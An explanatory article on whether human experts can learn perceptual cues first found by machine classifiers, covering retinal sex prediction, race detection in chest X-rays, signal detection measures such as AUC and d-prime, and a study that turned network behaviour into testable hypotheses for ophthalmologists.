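# Teaching human experts perceptual cues first discovered by machine classifiers

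## What it means to teach people a cue that a machine found

A classifier is a computer program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Some classifiers pick up patterns that experts in the field do not see. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) describe an example involving photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They asked ophthalmologists which of two photographs came from a man, and the doctors did no better than guessing. The researchers had found some features by studying a classifier, and after they taught these to the doctors, the doctors did better on a second test.

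A perceptual cue is any property of an image, a game position or a text that an observer can use to tell one category from another. A machine-found cue is one that a trained system used before any expert was known to use it. Most work on AI in expert fields aims to automate a task or to assist the person doing it. In a smaller line of research, mainly in medical imaging and board games, researchers study whether people can extract machine-found cues and teach them to others, and whether those others then do the task better without the machine's help.

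### Four steps

Any attempt of this kind has to complete four steps.

1. A machine detects a pattern, which shows in better-than-chance answers on cases outside its training data.
2. Someone isolates the pattern, as a sentence, a measurement or a set of telling examples.
3. Someone teaches it to people.
4. Those people pass an unaided test, meaning a test on new cases with no machine advice and no feedback.

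A classifier can be accurate without having found a cue worth teaching, because it may detect a pattern that has nothing to do with the property of interest. If a clinic photographed most of its male patients with one camera and most of its female patients with another, a program trained to identify a patient's sex could score well by recognising the camera. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious cue, and teaching it to doctors would mislead them.

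Researchers can fail to isolate a cue even when it is real. A common tool is the saliency map, which shows which parts of an image most influenced the classifier's output. Delavari and colleagues point out that such a map shows where the useful information is but doesn't describe it. It may show that the answer depends on the blood vessels, but not whether their number, thickness, colour or course matters. They also warn that clinicians may not be able to learn to use a newly found feature, which is why the researchers tested people.

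The unaided test must use new cases, because a learner who has memorised the training pictures will do well on them even without having learned the cue. It must not give feedback after each answer, because that would continue the teaching during the test. Learners must also take a similar test before the lesson, or nobody can tell how much the lesson added.

Teaching experts a cue is different from giving them machine advice at the moment of decision, which is far more common. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* is a typical example of such advice. Six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. In one task they had no help. In another they also saw the program's predicted class and its confidence, and in a third they saw boxes around the image regions that counted most towards the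 prediction. A design like this measures how well a doctor and a program do together. The doctors may also learn something, but we can't tell from their scores with the program running.

Teaching a machine's idea to another network is also different from teaching it to people, although one study can do both. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for teachable ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Before showing any ideas to human players, they tried each one on a "student" network, an earlier version of AlphaZero. The student's top move matched the finished version's in fewer than one in five of the positions that illustrated the idea. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest.

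Training gradually adjusted the student network's internal numbers so that the probabilities it gave to the possible moves came closer to the teacher's. People can't be trained this way. A human learner sees a position and a recommended line of play, and has to work out what matters in it. A student network's success is therefore evidence that the examples contain something learnable, and Schut and colleagues used it to filter for this. Only a test on humans can show whether people can learn it.

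### What machines know and what people know

Schut and colleagues describe the target of this research using two overlapping sets, M for what machines know and H for what humans know, where "know" covers concepts, knowledge and the abilities that depend on them. The overlap, M∩H, is what both have, and H−M is what only humans have. The research targets M−H, which is what machines have and humans lack. Schut and colleagues' standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

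In these terms, teaching a machine-found cue means moving it from M−H into the overlap. According to the same paper, most research on explaining AI systems stays inside the overlap because it describes the machine in concepts people already have.

Not every machine advantage belongs in M−H. The paper lists three possible sources of superhuman performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people do not possess. It sets the first aside and treats the other two together as superhuman knowledge. This seems right for teaching, since a person cannot learn to examine a million positions before each move. Even within M−H, some things will be too far from what a given learner already understands. The paper borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. The researchers chose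 top grandmasters as pupils partly because the new chess ideas might fall inside that zone for them.

The picture is useful, but it draws sharper boundaries than exist in practice. Researchers have to estimate H, and their estimates can be good or bad. Chess is a favourable case because players have built up and recorded their knowledge over a long period. For medical images, the usual evidence is that experts score at chance on a test. This shows that those experts do not currently use the cue, but not that it is hard to see, because they may never have had a reason to look for it. An ophthalmologist, for example, has little use for a way of telling a patient's sex from the retina. M−H therefore includes both patterns that people have tried and failed to find and patterns that nobody has looked for, which are probably easier to teach.

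### Perceptual learning

People get better at telling things apart through practice, which psychologists have long studied as perceptual learning. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, use that term for the improvement and "perceptual training" for the exercises that produce it. In the simplest form of training, a learner sees one image, gives an answer, learns immediately whether it was right, and moves on to the next.

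Early experiments used simple stimuli such as dots and line segments, often over thousands of trials. Training on medical images tends to be much shorter and can still work well. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, the learners had no medical background. According to a summary by Marris and colleagues, they identified fractures with about 90 percent accuracy after two sessions, compared with 94 percent for radiologists and radiology residents. The learners were not tested before training, but people in two similar experiments started at about 56 percent accuracy.

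Training gives more modest results on harder tasks. Marris and colleagues had 90 novices grade liver fat in ultrasound images on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person received 400 training trials with feedback over four sessions. Their average error fell by 0.59 to 0.79 of a grade (95 percent confidence interval) but stayed clearly above the experts'. Performance during training improved mainly in the first session and then levelled off.

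Perceptual learning with simple stimuli is often narrow, so practice at one orientation does little for another. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) found better transfer with complex images. Novices practised picking which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour, and their improvement carried over to X-rays they had not seen before. This is encouraging for teaching machine-found cues, since the unaided test requires the same kind of transfer.

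Teaching a machine-found cue differs in one large way, though, because there is no human expert to copy. Radiologists could already recognise fractures, tumours and fatty livers, so the training passed a skill from experts to novices.

Feedback needs only the correct label, which can come from a patient's file. In principle, someone could learn to tell male from female retinas by practising on labelled pairs, with the machine's only contribution being to show that the task is possible. So if a lesson combines a machine-found rule with practice and feedback, any improvement could come from the rule or from the practice with feedback. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that gets the same practice and feedback without the rule.

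### Cues people can state and cues they can only use

Some cues can be stated in a sentence, such as "The bone has a dark line across it", and a student can apply them the same day. Other cues guide a person's judgement without that person being able to say what they are. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* gives the example of recognising a face as male or female, which nearly everyone can do. The relevant information includes distances between points on the face, the contrast between the eyes or lips and the surrounding skin, the shape of the features, and the hair. Each of these is unreliable alone and people combine them quickly, which helps to explain why they struggle to put the skill into words. Such a cue can still be put into words later. Delavari and colleagues recount that novices quickly matched professionals at sexing day-old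 chicks, a skill reputed to take long experience, once researchers had explained a simple distinguishing feature to them.

A researcher can turn a stated cue into a measurement, test it on new images and discard it if it fails, before teaching it to students. Observers can learn an unstated cue only from examples, and they cannot easily check what they are relying on. If the training images contain a spurious cue, they may learn that one instead and never notice.

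Like an observer who uses a cue without stating it, a classifier gives answers that don't describe the cue behind them. Someone who wants to teach the cue can try to put it into words, or can instead choose examples that show it strongly. The choice depends partly on the cue, because a single visible feature should be possible to describe in a sentence, while a blend of many weak features probably is not.

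### One scale for networks and people

A classifier typically gives each image a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 where higher means "more likely male", whereas a doctor chooses "male" or "female". Comparing them requires a measure that works for both scores and choices.

The percentage of correct answers to single images is a poor candidate, because it depends on how willing the observer is to say "present". *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements in psychology. In this theory, the evidence about a case ends up as a single quantity in the observer's mind, much like a classifier's score. The quantity varies from case to case because perception is noisy, and the observer says "present" when it passes a threshold. Two people with equally good evidence but different thresholds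 can therefore get different percentages.

A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test largely avoids this. The observer sees one case of each class and must say which is which, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time on average. The observer doesn't need to set a threshold, only to pick the case with the stronger evidence.

The matching measure for a classifier is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a classifier gives three male retinas the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three female retinas the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a male image with a female one. An observer who uses these scores, and always calls the higher one male, would do as follows:

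| | Female, 0.7 | Female, 0.3 | Female, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 0.9 | right | right | right |
| Male, 0.6 | wrong | right | right |
| Male, 0.4 | wrong | right | right |

Seven of the nine choices are right, so the observer's 2AFC accuracy is 7/9, or about 78 percent. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the male image has the higher score, which is the same count and the same 7/9. (A tie would count as half.)

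Unlike AUC, accuracy on single images depends on the threshold. With the same scores, the classifier labels four of the six images correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and five at 0.35. A person's 2AFC result should therefore be compared with a network's AUC, not its accuracy.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the hit rate (the share of male images above the threshold) against the false alarm rate (the share of female images above it) as the threshold moves. The area equals the average hit rate when the threshold is set at each female score in turn. At 0.7, one of the three male scores lies above the threshold, and at 0.3 and 0.2, all three do. The average of 1/3, 1 and 1 is 7/9, the same as the share of correct pairs. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* gives the same argument for continuous scores, with an integral in place of the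 average.

The last measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two classes as the observer perceives them, in standard deviations. Suppose the evidence for each class follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages lie d′ apart. In a 2AFC test the observer is right when the male image's evidence exceeds the female image's. The difference between the two has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The chance that it is above zero is therefore

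AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The formula is a special case of one in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, which allows the two classes to have different spreads. When the spreads do differ, the short form is only an approximation.

A d′ of 0 gives 50 percent correct in a 2AFC test, a d′ of 1 gives 76 percent and a d′ of 2 gives 92 percent. The scale is useful because equal gains in percentage points can require different increases in d′. Going from 50 to 60 percent takes a rise of about 0.36, while going from 85 to 95 percent takes about 0.86. The scale also allows comparisons between different kinds of test. Someone with a d′ of 1 who judges one image at a time, with a threshold halfway between the classes, will get about 69 percent right,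 but with the same sensitivity will get 76 percent right in a 2AFC test.

Even on a common scale, equal scores do not mean that a person and a network use the same cue. A doctor and a classifier could both score 78 percent on the same pairs of images, one using the blood vessels and the other using the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To tell whether the cues differ, researchers need to compare which pairs each gets wrong, or test both on images that contain only one of the cues.

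## When a machine detects something experts cannot see

At least four reasons could explain why experts score at chance on a task that a classifier does well. Which one applies matters for teaching, because people may learn one kind of cue in an afternoon and never learn another.

### Four kinds of invisibility

The simplest reason experts miss a cue is that nobody has looked for it, as may be the case with signs of a patient's sex in the retina. If so, people should start to pick up the cue after a little practice on labelled images, and a researcher who measures ordinary features should find one that separates the classes well.

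A cue can also be too faint for people to see, because a digital image records differences in brightness that are too small for the eye to distinguish. Practice on the original images would then do little to help, though software that exaggerates the contrast might. The classifier should still work on images in which people can't see anything useful.

A diffuse cue is spread over many features that are each nearly useless alone. An observer who relied on one feature that separates two classes by a d′ of 0.3 would be right in 58 percent of 2AFC trials. If the observer adds up n independent features of this quality, the distance between the class averages grows by a factor of n, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √n, so the combined d′ is 0.3 × √n. Thirteen such features give an AUC of 0.78, and 79 give 0.97. Few people could weigh 79 features at once, even if they could see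 them all. With a diffuse cue, measurements of any single feature overlap heavily between the classes, combining features improves accuracy, and blanking out one part of the image barely reduces the classifier's accuracy.

The fourth possibility is that the cue is spurious. It may come from the camera, the clinic or a disease that happens to be more common in one class. Researchers can test the classifier on images from another hospital, or match the two classes for age, disease and anything else that might reveal the label. They can also train a model on the suspected variable alone and see how well it predicts the label. A fall in accuracy at another hospital does not prove that the cue is spurious, because patients there may have diseases that hide a real cue.

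A classifier can use several kinds of cue at the same time, so these tests may show a mixture.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Researchers at Google trained a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). On new patients, the network reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex in both UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Its AUC for identifying smokers was only 0.71.

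Later networks have mostly done less well. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built with software that lets doctors do this without writing code. The network's AUC on UK Biobank photographs was 0.93, and it labelled 86.5 percent of them correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, a referral centre that treats many patients with serious eye disease, accuracy fell to 78.6 percent. Most of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4 percent of those eyes and 85.4 percent of the others.

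*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) included patients with every kind of eye disease at the university hospital in Bern, kept photographs of any quality, and reached an AUC of 0.80. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore and reached 0.87 for single photographs. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) included only patients with diabetic retinopathy, and its two networks reached 0.72 and 0.75.

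| Study | Training images | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | UK Biobank volunteers and American diabetic patients | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | UK Biobank volunteers | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | Singapore residents aged 40 and over | 0.87 |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | Swiss hospital patients with any eye disease | 0.80 |
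| Delavari and colleagues (2025) | 2,071 | American patients with diabetic retinopathy | 0.72 and 0.75 |

Down the table, the AUC falls as the number of training images falls. The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because the Bern network had more than half as many as the one built by Korot and colleagues and still did far worse. Disease accounts for some of the difference because, as the Moorfields eyes suggest, it damages the structures that carry the information. Age matters too. For single photographs, the Singapore network reached an AUC of 0.89 for people under 65 and 0.82 for older people.

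The area a photograph covers may matter even more. The photographs in Poplin's study covered a standard 45-degree field, which normally includes both the optic disc and the macula, the central region around the fovea. The Bern photographs were not restricted to that field. When Munk and colleagues checked 260 of their network's answers, it had been right for 145 of the 206 photographs that clearly showed the disc and macula (70 percent), but for only 25 of the other 54, which is no better than guessing. In Singapore, photographs centred on the disc gave the best results, and the AUC was 0.69 on 649 photographs that left the disc out. Areas away from the disc therefore contain some information, but much less.

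The AUC also depends on whether it is calculated per photograph or per person. Betzler and colleagues had about ten photographs from each examination, and when they scored people instead of single photographs, the same network's AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.94. That 0.94 in Singapore is not directly comparable with the 0.80 in Bern, because the Singapore study used about ten photographs per person from a community sample healthier than eye clinic patients, while the Bern figure is for single photographs of patients.

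### What kind of cue it is

Part of the cue is visible once someone measures it. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Yamashita and colleagues measured ordinary features in the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers averaging about 26 years old. The features included the shape of the optic disc, the paths and angles of the blood vessels, and the colour of the retina around the disc. Women tended to have more oval discs, for example. A regression predicting sex from these measurements reached 77.9 percent. The abstract reports this as accuracy, but a later paper from the same group reports it as an AUC. The distinction matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so always answering "male" would have been right 68 percent of the time.

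No single fundus measurement predicts sex nearly as well as a classifier does. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) measured 54 features in 109 schoolchildren once a year. When the children were 11.5 years old on average, the features together predicted sex with an AUC of 0.73, but only five differed significantly between boys and girls, and about three would by chance. Even on those five, boys' and girls' values overlapped. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that a network gets its accuracy by combining many features, which would make the cue largely diffuse.

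In a letter with the same title as the study of the 112 volunteers, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) described training their own network on UK Biobank photographs. It labelled 82.9 percent of the test images correctly. They then covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80 percent of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores, they noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels differed between men and women. Yamashita's group had already measured such angles, because earlier work had found that women's eyes have a slightly different shape. The two groups found the same feature by different methods, which makes it more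 likely to be real.

Hand-measured features still perform worse than the best networks. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) puts them at 80.4 percent, against 97 percent for AI, and concludes that the list of features is incomplete. The amount of data may explain some of the gap. According to Delavari and colleagues, two networks that another group trained on about 2,000 images each reached only 0.60 and 0.71, less than Yamashita's group obtained from 112 eyes. Although the list is incomplete, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) still turned the measurements into a score between 0 and 1 in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, and looked for links with illness and smoking in 1,653 eyes.

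The evidence for a faint cue is weaker. Korot and colleagues' network correctly classified 77 percent of 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as ungradable. They take this as a sign that the network responds to slight variations in brightness that people probably can't see. However, the specialists also rejected photographs in which they could not rule out spots as small as a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A photograph can fail that standard and still show the disc and the main vessels clearly enough for the network to use an ordinary cue.

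Dieck's group tested one possible cue, a fine mosaic pattern among the light-sensitive cells. This pattern might arise in women with two X chromosomes because each cell switches one of them off at random. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers dropped the idea.

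### Checking for a spurious cue

When the Google result appeared, some ophthalmologists wondered, half-jokingly, whether the network was picking up traces of mascara. Make-up or eyelashes could have revealed a volunteer's sex, although the camera could not have, because UK Biobank used the same model for everyone. Poplin's group tested the network on new patients, but those patients came from the same two programmes as the training images, so the same cues could have been present in the test.

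Several later findings suggest that the cue is not purely spurious. At Moorfields, with a newer camera from the same manufacturer, accuracy in eyes without foveal disease was within about one percentage point of the UK Biobank figure. This comparison rests on 144 eyes, and the researchers could not rule out that some patients were in both datasets. Networks also do worse when the disc is missing or diseased, which mascara would not explain. In the schoolchildren, the AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The same children were photographed with the same camera every year, so the change fits the onset of puberty much better than a quirk of the equipment, though 109 children is a small sample.

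The Singapore result supports this only indirectly, because Betzler's group trained a new network there instead of using an existing one. Their success shows that retinas in that population also carry information about sex, but the cue could partly differ from the one in British eyes.

Disease is harder to rule out. In a 2025 study, Delavari and colleagues matched male and female patients for age, ethnicity, severity of retinopathy and long-term blood sugar, and the networks still told the sexes apart better than chance. Their saliency maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas maps from healthy eyes had highlighted the same structures in both sexes. The researchers suggest that diabetic damage may develop differently in women and men. If so, a network could use the damage to identify a patient's sex. That cue would be spurious in a lesson on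 how healthy retinas differ by sex, though it would be the finding of interest to diabetes researchers.

Newer models need the same checks. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that were pretrained on large image collections and then trained to recognise eye disease. These networks appear sensitive to the size and position of the retina in the image. Li's group built an alternative that uses only measurements of the blood vessels, and on one public dataset it matched a large pretrained network, at 91.1 percent accuracy. Limiting the cues a classifier can use in this way leaves researchers with fewer spurious ones to look for.

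### Race in X-ray images

Researchers have partly worked out which features of the retina indicate a patient's sex, but they have not managed this for a second well-known case, race in medical images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays from three large collections, the AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.97 to 0.99, and it was still 0.96 to 0.98 when each network was tested on the other two collections.

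The researchers looked for a spurious cue one variable at a time. A program given only a patient's body mass index had an AUC of 0.55, and programs given only the diagnoses scored no higher than 0.61. The researchers also clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density, and the networks still reached 0.94 to 0.96. In two of the three collections, the hospitals had X-rayed all patients in the same places and by the same procedures. The researchers accept that many small factors, such as scanner settings and technicians' habits, might together provide a useful signal, but they doubt that these explain the whole result.

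Then they degraded the images, retraining the networks on each altered version:

- They divided each X-ray into nine patches. Deleting any one patch left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and a single patch from the top row gave 0.87 or 0.88 by itself.
- They removed the coarse structure and kept only fine texture. The networks performed well even on images so altered that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.
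- They shrank the images. At 160 × 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels it stayed above chance.

The results with patches suggest that the cue is spread across the image, and those with texture that it is faint. The result with tiny images is the oddest, because sixteen grey squares contain no anatomy that anyone could name. Some of the information must therefore lie in the broad distribution of light and dark. Body shape could affect this distribution, and so could the way a hospital exposes and processes its X-rays. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible, so there is no rule to teach.

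The paper states that human experts cannot do this task, but it lists no experiment that tested radiologists. It bases the claim on the lack of any known marker. It also remarks that radiologists do not normally use or even see a patient's race when they read an image, so they may never have looked for such a marker. Given the results with degraded images, a simple cue seems unlikely, but the experiments don't establish how well a trained person would do.

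The researchers took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict patients' race from its internal activity. The new layer achieved an AUC of 0.86, which shows that a network can encode information about race without being trained to. If this led to errors for one group of patients, a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way of noticing.

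### How many machine-found cues are new

Sex and race are striking examples because researchers chose labels that experts had ignored. They don't show whether machines often find new signs of disease, which experts have spent more than a century looking for.

Anomaly detection is designed to find signs that experts have not identified. A program learns what healthy images look like and marks whatever departs from them, so nobody has to tell it which signs to find. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work for retinal disease. Most of the studies use optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The review lists nine signs that the programs have detected, all of which ophthalmologists already knew, including pockets of fluid, fatty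 deposits and areas of wasted tissue.

The review names two findings that may be new. One is a category of abnormality that the researchers could not link to any particular structure in the retina. The other is a pattern of punched-out gaps among the large blood vessels beneath the retina in patients with poor sight, found with a related method that also learns without labels. Members of the review's team worked on both.

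The count of two against nine may overstate how rare new cues are. The programs work best on signs with strong contrast and clear edges, as Wittmann's team point out, and miss subtler ones. People notice these features too, so this method tends to rediscover what experts have already found. It is also easier to check a program against a sign that doctors can label than to show that an unfamiliar pattern means anything. A classifier trained on an unusual label, such as sex, is more likely to find an unfamiliar cue, but someone then has to work out what the cue is.

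### Would practice have been enough?

If someone had shown ophthalmologists thousands of retinal photographs before 2017, asked "male or female?" each time, and then told them the answer, would they have learned to tell the difference without a machine?

Researchers disagree about what the machine contributed. In their paper on schoolchildren, Yamashita and colleagues say that ophthalmologists were surprised because they had only ever compared a few features at a time and had not realised that the task was possible. On this view, ophthalmologists were held back largely by their expectations. Korot and colleagues think that a network combines tiny variations across so many pixels that people could never match it, in which case more practice would help little. They also think that the features it uses may remain unknown.

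The closest thing to a test is an online quiz that Dieck and colleagues describe in their letter. Participants read a tutorial on visible differences such as the vessel angles, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more without feedback. The 210 people who finished averaged 54 percent, barely better than chance, and the ophthalmologists among them did no better than the others. Assuming no bias towards either answer, 54 percent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the letter's network. The best participants scored around 70 percent, but if 210 people guessed at random on 50 photographs, the top score would be about 69 percent on average.

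In the quiz, people who knew what to look for still did barely better than guessing, which suggests that the cue hadn't been missed simply because nobody had looked for it. They may have done poorly because they had only 50 practice images, compared with 400 trials for the novices who learned to grade liver fat, or because the tutorial steered them towards one weak feature when they needed to combine several. But the liver novices made most of their progress in the first session, so a longer course might not have helped much.

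Even if thousands of photographs would have been enough, no one had an obvious reason to organise such a course before the Google result suggested there was something to learn.

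## Teaching ophthalmologists to tell sex from a photograph of the retina

Three years after the online quiz, Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver taught a similar task with better results. They put a machine-found cue into words, checked the wording against new photographs, and gave a short lesson to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with retinal images. Both groups improved from about 52 percent correct to about 66 percent on a two-alternative forced-choice test.

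The researchers found the features to teach in four phases. They trained a network (development), looked for ideas in pictures of its behaviour (inspiration), tested those ideas on a small set of new photographs (exploration), and retested those that passed on a larger set (verification).

### Training a network that people could study

The first phase used 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. Of these, 3,146 came from ODIR, a public collection from many hospitals and cameras, and 1,600 came from Vancouver General Hospital. An ophthalmologist on the team removed blurred photographs and any eye with signs of disease, because a disease more common in one sex could have indicated the patient's sex. The researchers also mirrored every right eye to look like a left eye, to remove a difference unrelated to sex.

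They started from VGG16, a standard image network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and retrained it on 3,306 of the photographs. Its AUC was 0.658 on held-back photographs from the public collection and 0.728 on those from Vancouver. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing. Google's network had reached 0.97, but it was trained on about 540 times as many images.

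The group had a better network than VGG16. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a more complex network that reached 0.676 and 0.785 on the same test photographs. The researchers still used VGG16 for the second phase because its simpler structure produced pictures that people could understand more easily. That was probably necessary, but it meant that their ideas came from the weaker network.

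### What the two tools show

In the second phase, the researchers used two tools for looking inside a network, but only to generate hypotheses, because neither tool reliably shows what a network has learned.

The first tool was a saliency map, made with a method called Grad-CAM. VGG16 has a series of layers that scan an image for patterns. The last of these layers produces 512 small grids of numbers, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM turns the grids into a map in three steps:

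1. It takes the network's answer, such as "male", and works out how much the score for that answer would rise if the numbers in each grid rose slightly.
2. It averages this effect over the grid, which gives each pattern k a weight, w_k.
3. At each place in the image, it multiplies the strength of every pattern, A_k, by its weight and adds up the results. Negative totals become zero.

Map value = max(0, Σ w_k A_k)

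Because the third step adds the patterns together, the map shows where the network found useful information but not what it found. Suppose that one pattern is a dark line, with a weight of 0.5, and another is a fork in a blood vessel, with a weight of 0.3. A place with a line of strength 2 and no fork gets a value of 1.0. A place with a line of strength 0.8 and a fork of strength 2 also gets 1.0. The two places look equally bright on the map, although the network responded to a line in one and mainly to a fork in the other. The 512 patterns in a real network also have no names, unlike the two in this example.

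The researchers multiplied this coarse map by a second map made by guided backpropagation, which traces the model's answer back to individual pixels. The combined map has sharper outlines, but each pixel's value still shows only how much that pixel influenced the answer.

In both men and women, the maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. This added little to earlier work. Google's researchers had already found that their network's maps highlighted the disc in 78 percent of a sample of photographs and the vessels in 71 percent. Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues had used a network designed to be easier to interpret in *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets*. They found that the disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula for "female", but they could not name the features responsible.

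The second tool, activation maximisation, changes the image instead of explaining the answer. The network stays fixed, and a program adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score for "male" or "female":

new pixels = old pixels + step size × (rise in the score per unit change in each pixel)

Without restrictions, this procedure tends to produce a fine speckle that scores very high but that people can't interpret, so the researchers blurred the image slightly every ten steps. They tried various settings and kept the ones that gave the most readable pictures.

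When the program started from a real photograph and made it more "male", it added many thick, tube-like structures that resembled blood vessels. The optic disc also gained sharper edges and stood out more. The "female" versions had no added vessels, and the disc faded. In the earlier version of the paper, Delavari and colleagues also describe a dark ring around the disc in the male pictures. Vessels appeared in the male pictures even when the program started from random noise.

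These pictures loosely suggest what the network responds to, which a saliency map can't do. The program changes many things at once and exaggerates all of them. Extra tubes in a picture could mean that men have more vessels, wider vessels or darker vessels, and two people might describe the same picture differently. Delavari and colleagues accept that this phase is subjective and compare it to the start of any scientific project, when someone notices a pattern in nature and guesses at a rule. They may therefore have missed things. Other researchers had suggested that the macula differs between the sexes, but the group saw no such theme in its pictures and proposed no hypothesis about the macula's own appearance.

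### Fourteen hypotheses

The researchers turned their impressions into 14 statements that a computer could check. Three were that the optic disc is larger, brighter and sharper-edged in men. One was that the ring of retina just outside the disc is darker in men. Six concerned the share of the area covered by vessels in the whole photograph, in each of its four quarters and in the macula. Another was that the vessel-free zone at the fovea is larger in women. For the last three, a program traced the vessels and turned them into a network of branches joined at nodes. The researchers predicted that men would have more nodes, more branches and a greater total length.

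Cameras differ in how much they magnify the eye, so the researchers divided sizes by the distance between the disc and the fovea where this mattered. Each ring measurement covered a band with a width of 0.4 times the disc's radius.

In the third phase, the researchers measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, half from men and half from women, and kept those that differed between the sexes at the 5 percent significance level. With 14 tests, chance alone would produce 0.7 false positives on average. They accepted this risk because a stricter threshold might have excluded small but real differences. They reported that nine features met the threshold, but in their results table a tenth, vessel coverage in the macula, also met it. That feature is missing from the retest.

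In the fourth phase, the researchers measured the nine features in 400 more photographs. This time they corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The ring's darkness had the third-smallest p-value of the nine, so its raw value of about 0.008 became 0.023. Five features remained significant after the correction. In the table below, d is the difference between the average man and the average woman, in standard deviations.

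| Hypothesis | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 photographs | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel coverage in men, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Larger disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
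| More vessel coverage in men, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| More vessel coverage in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |
| Larger vessel-free zone in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |

Every difference shrank, most by more than half. This usually happens when people select the largest effects in a small sample, because some of those effects were large by luck. Doctors taught after the third phase would have learned to look for a larger disc in men, which seemed to be one of the clearer signs but failed the retest. The fourth phase is therefore the most useful part of the method to copy.

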